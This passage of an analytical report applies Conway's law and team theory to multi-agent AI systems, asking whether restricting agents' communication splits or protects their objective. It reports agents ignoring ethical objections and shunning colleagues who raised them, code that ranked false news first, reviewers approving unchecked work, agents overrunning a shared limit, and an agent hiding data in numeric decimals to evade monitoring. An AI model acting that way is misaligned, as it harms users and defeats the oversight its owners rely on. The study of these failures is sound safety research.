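| Kanamarlapudi and K | who drafts, reviews and merges | AI judges' scores of design documents | one score in twelve |

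Testing the second claim requires an experiment that varies the channels among agents and then measures how modular their code is, for instance by its propagation cost. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiment. The task would have to leave the code's structure open, unlike Destefanis and Aste's, which fixed most of it in advance. The agents would also have to be unable to read each other's files. The experiment needn't be expensive. At list prices, the text that eight agents wrote in one of Destefanis and Aste's runs would have cost about $2.50 to $4.30.

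### The augmented Conway hypothesis

In most firms, people and agents will work on the same program, so neither of the two claims covers the whole situation. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose what they call the augmented Conway hypothesis. It concerns four networks:

- human communication, or which people talk to each other;
- agent delegation, or which agents hand work to which others;
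- context dependency, or which work relies on the same information;
- software dependency, or which parts of the program depend on each other or change together.

The networks connect different kinds of things, so researchers can't add them up directly. Wang and Liu suggest translating each into links between the same units, such as modules. In the shop, the people responsible for the basket and the shipping rates may never talk, but one coordinating agent may have assigned the work on both, or the agents writing them may have read the same specification. Either would be a path for coordination between the two modules that a survey of people's conversations would miss.

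The hypothesis is that delegation and shared context help to explain how a program's parts change together and how well they fit, even after accounting for human communication. Wang and Liu list outcomes they could use, including how often agents redo work, how often changes conflict, how long a change takes and how many defects follow. A researcher could predict these for each pair of dependent modules from human communication alone, then add the agents' delegation and shared-context networks and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Wang and Liu present no data yet.

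Measuring shared context will take care. Wang and Liu describe an online store that splits the order status "cancelled" in two, to separate orders that customers cancelled from those that closed because nobody paid. If one agent works from the old definition and another from the new, each can write correct code that fails when combined. A researcher who recorded only that both agents had read the definition would count a link between them that did not help them write compatible code.

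Most of the listed outcomes concern how well the work goes, so they would test the idea behind congruence more directly than they would test Conway's law. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because engineers will often delegate work along existing module boundaries. The delegation network would then match the software without having shaped it. Researchers could address this by randomly choosing which agents receive a shared specification, while keeping the people and the original modules the same.

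## How dividing work can divide goals

Conway's law is about a product's structure. Before asking whether communication also affects a product's objective, we have to define "objective", because people use the word for at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The aim assigned is what someone with authority told a group, or one part of it, to achieve. The aim pursued is what each part tries to achieve, whatever its instructions. The objective served is the one the combined output reflects, whether or not anyone chose it.

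Suppose the shop's owner tells every team to win customers who come back, and estimates that each one is worth €60. The delivery team's manager gets a monthly report that covers only postage, so the team starts trying to cut postage. It moves 1,000 parcels a month to a slower carrier that charges €1 less per parcel, and the delays lose the shop 50 returning customers a month. The shop now gives up one returning customer for every €20 it saves, so its actions imply a value per customer that nobody chose and the owner would reject.

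An organization can end up serving the wrong objective even when every team pursues the aim it was given. Suppose a shop's checkout team promises delivery in two days, because customers are more likely to come back if they know when a parcel will arrive. The delivery team also wants customers to come back, so it chooses a carrier that takes four days but never breaks anything. Each choice makes sense separately, but together they make the shop break its promise on every order, as if it cared only about the first sale.

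A team's own figures can also lead it to the choice that is better for the company. If the delivery team were also charged €60 in the postage report for each customer lost to a late parcel, the slow carrier would save it €1,000 a month in postage but cost it €3,000 in lost customers. The team would go back to the faster carrier, even though it still cared only about its own figures.

We can learn an organization's assigned aim from its mission statement, and we may learn the aims its staff pursue by interviewing them, but we have to look at its output to find the objective its work serves. A single lost parcel could be a mistake, so we would need to see the same trade-off in many orders.

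### Conway on the sponsor's intent

Early in his 1968 paper, which Softpanorama reprints, Conway observed that many of a designer's choices are also personal decisions about the designer's own future. He warned that ordinary management incentives can motivate choices that "subvert the intent of the sponsor", meaning whoever commissioned the design. He also thought that designers probably choose differently when they will have to carry out their own recommendations than when someone else will.

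Conway's examples included the choice of a safe contractor over a promising one and the size of the design group. He argued that managers will want bigger organizations as long as their prestige depends on their budgets, and that once a design organization exists, somebody will use it. He suspected that the most common factor behind badly designed systems was a design organization "in need of work". He referred readers to John Kenneth Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* for a fuller account of how such organizations behave.

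In these examples, managers pursue a different aim from the one they were assigned because they stand to gain from it. A manager who spoke to the sponsor every day would have the same temptation, so Conway's remark is not evidence that communication shapes goals. He came closer to that idea when he wrote that every act of delegation narrows somebody's scope of inquiry, and with it the range of designs the group can effectively pursue. But he did not claim that a narrower scope of inquiry also narrows what people want.

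### How tasks come with sub-goals

Herbert Simon and his colleagues Richard Cyert and James March, who worked at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, had a theory of how dividing work can divide goals. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien trace it to the limits of attention. Nobody can consider every side of a decision at once, so an organization gives each member a task small enough to think about, and senior people's decisions set the limits within which junior people decide. Each task has its own sub-goal. This is useful because a delivery team would take too long to send a parcel if it had to weigh everything the shop cares about before choosing a box.

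When work is divided, people may come to treat their sub-goal as the goal. Division of labor also affects what they notice, because someone who works on postage all day sees mostly postage. March and Simon suggested in 1958 that communication channels matter too, because they determine what information reaches whom and how aware people are of the consequences of their actions. If they are right, closing a channel could narrow people's aims as well as their knowledge.

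#### Twenty-three managers and a steel company

DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested part of this theory in 1958. O'Reilly's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, an excerpt from a book on decision making, gives some of the numbers. Twenty-three middle managers (six in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other functions) read a long case about a steel company and named the problem that a new president should deal with first. Of the sales managers, 83% (five of six) named sales, compared with 29% (five of seventeen) of the others.

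This is a small study. If the ten managers who named sales were a random draw from the 23, at least five of the six sales managers would be among them about 3.5% of the time. If one fewer sales manager had named sales, that probability would be about 13%. The managers also weren't assigned to their departments at random, and some may have gone into sales because they already thought selling mattered most.

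Even if the result is solid, it is more about what managers perceive than what they want. A sales manager asked about the whole company could want it to succeed and honestly believe that it needed better sales. But if five departments each believe this about their own work, their decisions may still conflict.

#### The later studies

Later attempts to confirm the finding mostly failed. *Selectivity and selective perception* (Walsh, 1988) measured managers' entire work histories and their beliefs, then gave them a loosely defined decision problem. The managers were less narrow than researchers had come to expect. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995) found in a field study of top executives that the functions they had worked in had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments.

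Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two had disagreed because their procedures differed. Managers saw more widely when the researchers encouraged them to name more problems. Someone who notices five problems but is allowed to name only the most urgent will look narrow. Beyer and colleagues also found that experience in an area mostly went with perceiving less, so experience may blind people to some things as well as alert them to others.

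Research on careers has been no more consistent. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, surveyed top managers of large diversified firms and found no link between their career experiences and their beliefs about how to manage such a firm. They also describe two earlier studies of whether chief executives with backgrounds in finance, accounting or law prefer to expand by buying other companies. The samples were comparable, but only one study found this preference.

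These studies don't all test the same claim. Dearborn and Simon grouped people by their current department, whereas Stimpert and Duhaime looked at the past careers of people who now ran whole firms. A former salesperson who now runs a firm has a reason to look beyond sales. The results are all consistent with sub-goals coming with a position and fading when people leave it, but none of these studies followed people as they changed jobs.

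People's department probably affects which problem they mention first. It is less likely to stop them from seeing others, since managers took a broader view when they were simply encouraged to name more problems.

### Firms without a single goal

Departments may need to differ in their goals. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared the sales, production and research units of several firms in 1967. Researchers had to keep up with science, salespeople with the market, and production with technical and economic demands. As a result, the units differed in what people aimed at and how far ahead they looked, among other things. Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences differentiation, and they called bringing the units' efforts together integration. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management texts, the firms that did best economically achieved both.

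This is a correlation among a few firms, and a successful firm can more easily afford to do both. But it suggests that an owner shouldn't give every department the same goals, because a research unit that worried about this month's sales as much as the salespeople do would probably do little research.

One way to integrate such units is to employ integrators, managers whose formal job is to coordinate specialized units over which they have no authority. According to *Organizational adaptation to interdependence shifts*, researchers know a good deal about how integrators help when everyone knows which units depend on each other, but less about what happens when those dependencies are unknown. The aligner makers faced unknown dependencies when their established habits of communication no longer fitted the machine they were trying to build.

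Cyert and March went further in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They suggested that the people with a stake in a firm usually have conflicting goals, so the departments have no stable, consistent set of objectives to share. They described several ways firms cope with this. One is local rationality, in which each department solves its own problems according to its own few goals, and nobody solves the firm's problems as a whole. Another is to attend to conflicting goals in turn. A firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers may deal with production first and the customers later. Cyert and March called this the quasi-resolution of conflict, because the goals still conflict but the firm doesn't confront them at the same time.

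The goal the online shop serves can therefore change over time. Suppose the owner presses the delivery team for speed in December, when customers complain, and for savings in January, when the bills arrive. Over a year, the two might balance out. But if the team signs a two-year contract with a slow carrier in January, the shop will favor savings over speed for the next two Decembers. Many decisions about a product are hard to reverse, and each may preserve whatever goal had people's attention when it was made.

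There is indirect evidence that firms behave this way. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 2008 study of the insurance industry in which Greve attributed firms' growth to a shift of attention to size once they had met their profit goals. Greve inferred this shift from the pattern of growth, which could have other explanations, since profitable firms also have more money to grow with.

Local rationality explains how sensible people can produce a result that none of them would defend. Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, proposed showing this with computer simulations. The modeler assumes that each business decision is meant to be rational, sets out what limits the person making it, and then looks for the reasoning behind even the most counterintuitive behavior of the whole system. In the shop, the slow carrier is a sensible choice for a delivery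 manager who sees only the postage report, though it looks like a blunder without that context.

### One goal, different information

In real firms, departments differ in what they know, what they want and what they get paid for, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from poor communication and how much from conflicting aims. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, isolates the effect of information by studying teams, defined as groups whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. Each member follows a decision rule that specifies an action for everything the member might learn. Team theory is used to find the set of rules that gives the best average result, and then to calculate how much better the team could do with an extra message. This gain is the value of the channel that carries the message, and the team can compare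 it with the channel's cost.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the shop's help desk and its warehouse each choose a closing time every day. The help desk closes x steps after 5 p.m. and the warehouse y steps after 5 p.m., where a step is ten minutes and a negative number means closing early. The best closing time for the help desk depends on when customers call, which only the help desk knows. Today its target is 6, or 6 p.m. The best time for the warehouse depends on when the carrier comes, which only the warehouse knows, and today its target is 0. The shop also loses if the two close at different times, because the help desk can't trace a parcel after the warehouse staff have gone home. The group wants to maximize

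−(x − 6)² − y² − (x − y)².

The first term penalizes missing the help desk's target, the second penalizes missing the warehouse's, and the third penalizes the mismatch. Both sides know how the score works but not each other's target, which each expects to average 0.

If they can exchange messages, each knows both targets. The best x for any y is halfway between 6 and y, or x = (6 + y)/2. The best y for any x is halfway between 0 and x, or y = x/2. Only x = 4 and y = 2 satisfy both equations, so the help desk closes at 5:40, the warehouse closes at 5:20, and the score is −4 − 4 − 4 = −12.

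Now suppose they share the goal but can't exchange messages. The help desk doesn't know y, but because the losses are squares, it needs only the average of y to find its best choice, x = (6 + average y)/2. If the warehouse always halves its own target, y averages 0 and the best x is 3, half the help desk's target. By the same reasoning, the warehouse should halve its target too. Neither can do better while the other follows this rule, and because the score is concave (it curves downward in every direction), no other pair of rules does better on average. Today they choose 3 and 0, and the score is −9 − 0 − 9 = −18.

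Finally, suppose the help desk and the warehouse each pursue only their own target. The help desk closes at 6 and the warehouse at 5, so both hit their targets exactly, but the mismatch costs 36.

| | x | y | Help desk misses target | Warehouse misses target | Mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal, messages | 4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Shared goal, no messages | 3 | 0 | −9 | 0 | −9 | −18 |
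| Own targets only, no messages | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −36 | −36 |
| Own targets only, messages | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −36 | −36 |

Removing the messages lowers the result by 6 points, and removing the shared goal as well lowers it by another 18. Restoring the messages without the shared goal doesn't reverse the drop (last row). If each side cares only about its own target, knowing the other's target gives it no reason to change anything.

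#### How far the example generalizes

The proportions don't depend on today's targets. If the two targets vary independently around 0, each with variance v, the average loss is 2v/3 with messages, v without them, and 2v when each side pursues only its own target. These averages are in the same ratio as 12, 18 and 36.

They do depend on how much the mismatch matters. If we multiply the third term by a number k, narrowing the aims takes away 1 + 2k times as many points as losing the messages did. For k = 1, this is the factor of three in the table. With k = 4, losing the messages takes away 12.8 points and narrowing the aims takes away another 115.2. With k = ¼, the losses are 1.2 and 1.8 points. So the more two parts depend on each other, the more it matters that the people who make them care about the fit.

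A lack of communication can do more harm than a divided goal. If the help desk and the warehouse had no preferred times and only needed to close at the same time, they would have no conflicting targets, but without a message or a custom they could only guess when to close. In this example, the two departments also know exactly how the score works and what to expect of each other on average, which real departments seldom do.

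In this example, the two sides also don't have to share the whole goal. The help desk's choice of x has no effect on the second term, y², so it would make the same choices if it ignored the warehouse's target, as long as it still cared about the mismatch. The same is true of the warehouse. The owner can therefore have each team care only about its own target and how its work fits with the work it affects.

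### When losing a channel also narrows aims

Closing the channel takes the group from −12 to −18. The dependency remains, since the mismatch still counts. The group would fall to −36 only if losing messages also changed what the help desk and the warehouse try to achieve.

That could happen if they forgot about the mismatch, or never learned of it. Suppose the help desk wants the whole shop to do well but doesn't know that the warehouse's hours affect its work. It will close at 6 because that looks best for the shop, and if the warehouse is equally unaware, the score will be −36 even though both teams are perfectly loyal. From outside, this looks the same as a divided goal until someone explains the dependency. Loyal teams will then change their hours at once, while teams that care only about their own targets won't. Most of the engineers at Pratt & Whitney who mistook strong interfaces for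 weak ones were presumably loyal but unaware of the dependencies.

March and Simon's suggestion about channels matters here. If people learn the consequences of their actions mainly from those who suffer them, cutting off a channel may remove the complaints that remind the help desk why closing times should match. Over months, the help desk might come to treat its own target as the whole job. This is plausible, but the studies of managers can't confirm it, because they compared people by department, career or the question they were asked, and didn't cut off any channels.

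Rewards can narrow people's aims even when they communicate as much as before. In a 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several tasks, paying more for one draws some attention away from the others. Jonaityte and Warglien cite evidence that workers paid by the piece are less likely to help their colleagues, and that when a reward depends on a distant evaluation, effort often peaks just before it and falls afterwards. The delivery team in the earlier example could have talked to the checkout team all day and still chosen the slow carrier, because its manager's report showed only postage.

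Adding the missing cost to such a report may not be enough either. Jonaityte and Warglien describe research in which monitoring and fining people who underperformed significantly reduced their effort. A delivery team that had been doing its best for customers might do less for them once the report included a cost for each customer lost.

Messages can still limit the damage when only one side has narrowed its aim. Suppose the help desk insists on closing at 6 while the warehouse still cares about the whole shop. Without messages, the warehouse expects the help desk to close at around 5, so it chooses 0 and the score is −36. If it learns that the help desk will stay open until 6, it chooses 3, which means closing at 5:30, and the score rises to −18.

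## Whether restricting communication among AI agents would split their objective

An experiment on the structure of agents' programs wouldn't settle which aims those programs serve. On that question, two arguments lead to opposite recommendations for engineers.

The case for restricting communication is about aims that nobody assigned:

1. A group can pursue an unassigned aim only if its members' plans fit together.
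2. Their plans can fit together only if they have channels for exchanging messages.
3. So a group with fewer channels is less likely to pursue an unassigned aim.

The case against restriction is about the aim that the owner did assign:

1. The assigned aim contains trade-offs that cross the boundaries between the agents' parts.
2. Agents with no channel between them can't settle those trade-offs together.
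3. Each agent therefore settles them by its own sub-goal.
4. So the combined work serves a balance that nobody chose.

### Whether an unassigned aim needs a common plan

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a hypothetical example which seems to show that restricting communication among AI agents wouldn't split their objective. A social networking site runs a group of moderation bots, each programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together, the bots steadily shift users' political views without needing to coordinate their plans.

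Whether the shift counts as an aim depends on which meaning of "objective" we use. It is part of the objective served, because the site's output reflects it. But the bots aren't pursuing it. If somebody changed one bot's settings and the shift stopped, the other bots would carry on as before, whereas a group pursuing the shift would look for another way to bring it about. The claim that members' plans must fit together is plausible for aims a group pursues this persistently. Side effects can occur without plans that fit together, so restricting communication won't reliably prevent them.

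### Coordination without messages

Agents might carry out a shared plan without direct communication channels. They can affect each other through shared files, and copies of one model may act alike without any messages.

A small driving test in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* supports the point about copies. In every simulation, two language models had the same goal of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary versions of the model failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After researchers trained one on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

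*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examines coordination without messages in more detail. In its game, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's numbers or know how many agents are playing. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 50 and each of ten agents proposes 4. The total is 40, which is too low. If they all go up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and if they keep reacting identically, the total will swing back and forth. They can reach 50 if five agents move to 6 while the other five stay at 4.

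Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with an occupation and personality traits. In the third, agents got a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl then measured how much information the numbers of any three agents, taken together, gave about the group's next error. The amount was significant only in the third condition. Agents in that condition also had the most distinct individual habits, so they had taken on stable roles without exchanging messages.

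The evidence has limits. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions. On one of Riedl's tests for group-level structure, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, so that finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate. The agents were also all assigned the same aim, so the experiment shows that they can divide up roles without channels, but not that they can settle on a new purpose without them.

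Riedl's agents did share a signal, because the feedback of "too high" or "too low" depended on what all of them had done. An owner who closed every channel among the shop's agents but showed them all the same daily sales total would give them a similar signal. More accurately, agents' plans can fit together only if the agents receive some information that depends on what the others do, or are similar enough to guess what the others will do. Messages are the richest source of such information, but shared feedback can also provide it.

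### Whether fewer channels means less risk

Even if agents could share plans only by message, removing some of the channels between them might not stop a plan from spreading. Ten agents have 45 possible channels, but nine are enough to connect them all in a chain or around a hub, so an engineer could close the other 36 and a plan could still reach everyone. To prevent this, the engineer would have to divide the agents into groups with no path between them, and each group could still settle on its own aim.

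Thinning the connections between agents does seem to weaken their influence on each other, however. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that gave agents helpful or harmful information and counted how often their answers changed. Both kinds of information had less influence in sparse networks than in dense ones. The experiments used different questions for each network, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact sizes of these effects.

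*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) isolates the effect of a single message by comparing otherwise identical agents, some of which receive a recommendation from another agent before they act. Hiding or delaying the recommendation reduced violations on optional tasks, but according to the paper, withholding a message can also prevent an agent from finishing a job safely. The tasks were artificial and involved one action each, so they can't show how often messages cause harm in real systems.

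Some evidence suggests that conversation also changes what agents will accept. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models judged moral dilemmas alone and then after discussing them in pairs or threes. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group. These were opinions about imaginary cases, and an agent might act differently. Still, nobody had told the groups to value the greater good more highly, so the finding offers some support for restricting communication, which experiments on coordination don't. It also casts doubt on the assumption that open communication keeps a group faithful to its original aims.

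### Trade-offs that cross the agents' parts

The case against restricting communication starts from the claim that the assigned aim contains trade-offs that no single agent can settle alone. The number of these trade-offs depends on how the owner divides the work. If one agent sets a shop's shipping fee, promises delivery dates and chooses the carrier, it can settle the trade-off between fast delivery and cheap postage itself. A large project will probably always have some trade-offs that involve several agents, because its parts draw on the same money and time.

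Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an example from a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for each command, but together they ran about three times that many. Teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when Heng showed them the running total. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it, and progress on the task didn't fall. Five runs are very few, but the result suggests that agents can fail to keep to a shared limit even when they can see it.

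Whether agents need a channel to settle a trade-off depends on what they can already see. Heng proves that an agent can always act acceptably if and only if, whatever it sees, there is at least one action that would be acceptable in every situation consistent with everything it can see.

Suppose the shop's delivery agent can see a parcel but not whether the checkout agent promised delivery in two days. If the owner insists on the fast carrier for promised parcels and the cheap one for the rest, neither carrier is acceptable in both cases, so the delivery agent will be wrong in one of them however well it reasons. If the owner is willing to pay for the fast carrier every time, the delivery agent doesn't need to know what checkout promised. So an owner can sometimes do without a communication channel by paying for an option that suits every case.

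Heng also tested the condition on 40 tasks in which an agent had to work out the current value of a setting that several teams had been changing. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last change. When it couldn't, it solved between 12 and 17, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, extra reviewers and majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. A more capable model therefore would not make up for the missing fact.

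Agents that have a communication channel may not use it well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators helped identify 14 kinds of failure, grouped as poor specifications, failures between agents, and poor checking. The failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring what another agent said and not asking for clarification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the failures that emerge when agents deliberate over several rounds, and notes that one failure may have several interacting causes. It examined only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often deliberation goes wrong.

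### What agents do with a trade-off nobody has settled

The claim that each agent falls back on its own sub-goal has the most direct evidence. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

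The study uses 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy answers a client's request, and each request resembles conduct that led to a real enforcement action by a US agency. In one of these, a bank wants to earn more from lending, and its data show that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who extend their loans and pay late fees. The consultants have different roles and communicate by email. AI graders score the final proposal for business value and for ethics, which the study measures by how well the proposal follows the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude.

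In the other two tasks, a manager agent divides a programming job among coding agents. One team builds a news recommender for a site where false stories attract more views. The other writes a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers then run the finished programs and count views, false articles, costs and missed cases.

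With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. The ethics gap is partly due to single agents refusing the job more often, which earns a high ethics score. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in the consultancy tasks, since leaving them out reduced it from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which system wrote each proposal also rated the teams' proposals lower, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

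#### How the ethical concern got lost

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering them. A single agent working on the whole problem always considered the ethics explicitly. Second, when consultants raised concerns, colleagues focused on their own tasks ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those who had objected, although they were still able to.

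In one run of the news task, the team's documentation gave the aim as minimizing misinformation, but its ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. In the end, 88% of the team's top 50 articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent, and they had 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million. Shen and colleagues explain that one agent wrote the documentation and another the code, and that neither saw the other's work. But the coding agents all had access to the same files, so they could have looked. The agent that wrote the ranking code may have misunderstood what the score was for. If so, the program put views ahead of accuracy although no agent had that objective.

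#### How far the result goes

The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the later Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
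| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis policy | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. There was no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. Stronger models have appeared since, and we can't tell from these results how they would behave.

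An agent may settle an open trade-off by drawing on its training or guessing what the owner would want, not only by following its sub-goal. The case against restricting communication is weaker for models that take the wider purpose into account while doing a narrow task.

The study compares a divided job with an undivided one, and the consultants could email throughout, so it also doesn't test what happens when agents can't communicate. Its closest test of communication channels is a sample of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, arranged as hierarchies, around a hub, as flat groups or at random, with contact lists drawn up in different ways. The arrangement made little difference to either score, which counts against a simple claim that communication structure determines a group's aims. But the consultancies also differed in size, roles and instructions, which could easily have hidden a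 modest effect of the channels.

Conflicting aims had a clearer effect. In some of the 90 consultancies, the researchers told some or all of the agents to ignore ethics. A consultancy was on the frontier if no other beat it on business or ethics without doing worse on the other. In every consultancy on the frontier, either all of the agents had been told to ignore ethics or none had. The mixed groups sacrificed ethics without a proportionate gain for the business.

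### A full statement of purpose

An owner who wants to restrict communication among agents could try to prevent a split by telling each agent the whole objective, including how much of one goal to give up for another. The agents could then make many trade-offs the same way without communicating. Similarly, a detailed specification let two coding agents that never communicated pass well over half their tests.

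Cemri and colleagues found that clearer role descriptions improved success by 9.4 percentage points in one of their tests. This modest gain was in whether agents finished the task, not in whose interests the result served.

A shared statement of purpose can't supply current facts, such as whether a particular customer has a delivery promise, and it may not lead every agent to behave the same way. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that alignment "constrains local behavior while topology determines global behavior". It reports that when all the agents had identical normative instructions, changing the order in which they took turns still led to very different outcomes. This is a position paper, and such a result can't justify its title, which denies that safety depends on alignment at all. But the result does show that a group's decisions can depend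 on something its statement of purpose doesn't mention, in this case turn order.

An owner would also have to foresee the trade-offs. A delivery agent instructed to "win customers who come back" can't work out from that whether to pay €2 more for a faster carrier. It could if it were instructed to "spend up to €60 to keep a customer" and knew how much a late parcel affects the customer's chance of coming back.

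### A reviewer who sees the whole

Another remedy is to have an agent compare the finished work with the original aim, which seems to help. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the high-level objective, the success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, more than they gained from clearer roles.

A check like this helps only if the reviewer actually looks for conflicts, though. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, coding agents had to approve each other's work, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve without looking for conflicts with their own parts. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved another agent's plan that maximized misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that alignment is another agent's job.

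A reviewer that can read everything and send work back to anyone also partly undoes the restriction, because it connects all the agents and could spread a bad idea as easily as a good one. An owner could limit this by having the reviewer accept or reject work without comments. The agents would then have to guess what was wrong, much as Riedl's agents had to guess who should change their numbers.

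### Why both arguments can be right

The two arguments concern different failures, so closing a single channel can make the first failure less likely and the second more likely. The survey found that sparse connections weaken both helpful and harmful information, as we would expect if both arguments were right. A channel that makes corrections easy to send also makes schemes easy to send, unless something inspects the content.

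The choice then depends on how likely each failure is and how much it costs. Suppose that with open channels, 5% of projects end up with a split objective and 0.2% with an unassigned aim, and that closing the channels changes these figures to 25% and 0.1%. These numbers are invented. If a split objective costs €100 and an unassigned aim costs L, the expected cost is

- with open channels, 0.05 × 100 + 0.002 × L = 5 + 0.002L;
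- with closed channels, 0.25 × 100 + 0.001 × L = 25 + 0.001L.

Closing the channels is worthwhile only if L is more than €20,000. For a small shop, L is probably less than that. For agents running a power grid, a rare failure could cost so much that the owner should accept many ordinary failures to avoid it, although a split objective could be a disaster there too. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities, and the chance of an unassigned aim is the hardest to estimate.

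The calculation also assumes that closing channels lowers that chance. It might not if the agents are copies of one model and receive a common signal, and then the owner would have more split objectives and no benefit.

### Sharing the purpose and restricting the messages

A middle course is to tell all the agents the whole purpose but limit what they can send each other while they work. The delivery agent would know that a returning customer is worth €60 and that late parcels lose customers, but it couldn't discuss plans with the checkout agent. This resembles partial mirroring in firms, where people know about more of the product than the part they work on.

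The numerical example of the help desk and warehouse gives some reason for optimism. The two sides lost 24 points when they had neither a shared goal nor messages, and a shared goal alone recovered 18 of them. But both sides in that example knew exactly how their choices affected each other.

The middle course gives up more than the remaining six points. An agent that notices a problem outside its part can't report it, and the most troublesome interfaces are often ones nobody knew about when writing the instructions. Any mistake in the statement of purpose reaches every agent, and none of them can raise doubts with the others. If the owner forgets to mention refunds, for example, all the agents may neglect them.

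Telling agents the whole purpose also removes some protection against their pursuing aims nobody assigned. Agents that know the purpose can better predict what the others will do, and Riedl's results suggest that thinking about the others helps agents coordinate without messages. An owner who worries mainly about unplanned coordination might therefore prefer to keep the agents ignorant of each other's work, and accept that this makes a split in their objective more likely.

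Restricting communication would lose less if agents could still exchange facts but not plans. The checkout agent could fill in a field for the promised delivery date, and the delivery agent could read it. Under Heng's condition, a fact needs such a field if it changes which actions are acceptable. In one of his studies, a procedure for finding a sufficient set of facts needed only 28% of the resources required to share every field. Agents could still use fields to pass other information, like the imagined agent that hid an expiry date in the decimals of an item's weight. But an engineer can round a number or check a date far more easily than monitor a free conversation.

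It is better to enforce limits on the whole group, such as a budget, with ordinary software than to rely on the agents to respect them. The software can refuse any spending over the limit or give each agent a fixed share. Fixed shares require no messages between agents, but they leave money unused when one agent runs out while another has plenty left.

### An experiment that could separate the arguments

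None of these studies varied agents' channels and their knowledge of the purpose separately and then measured which trade-offs their work served. An experiment could do this with a version of the online shop. A checkout agent, a catalogue agent and a delivery agent would write the program, and the owner's purpose would state that keeping a customer is worth €60. Four groups of teams would differ only in two ways:

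| | Every agent gets the full purpose | Each agent gets only its sub-goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Channels open** | the usual advice for a team | division of aims without a restriction |
| **Channels closed** | the middle course at its strictest | both restrictions at once |

The experimenters wouldn't ask the agents what they wanted. They would run each finished shop on thousands of simulated orders and infer the objective from its choices. For each order, a fast carrier costs some extra amount and reduces the chance of losing the customer. If the shop stops paying for the fast carrier when the extra cost exceeds c, and the fast carrier reduces the chance of losing the customer by d, the shop is acting as if a customer were worth

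V = c / d.

The trade-off must also involve more than one agent's part of the work. Suppose half the customers have a delivery promise, which only the checkout agent handles. A fast carrier reduces the chance of losing a customer by 5 percentage points if there is a promise and by 1 point if there isn't. The most extra postage worth paying is therefore 60 × 0.05 = €3.00 with a promise and 60 × 0.01 = €0.60 without one. A loyal delivery agent that doesn't know who has a promise would use the average reduction of 3 points and pay up to €1.80 extra for any customer. An agent whose only objective is cheap postage would never pay extra.

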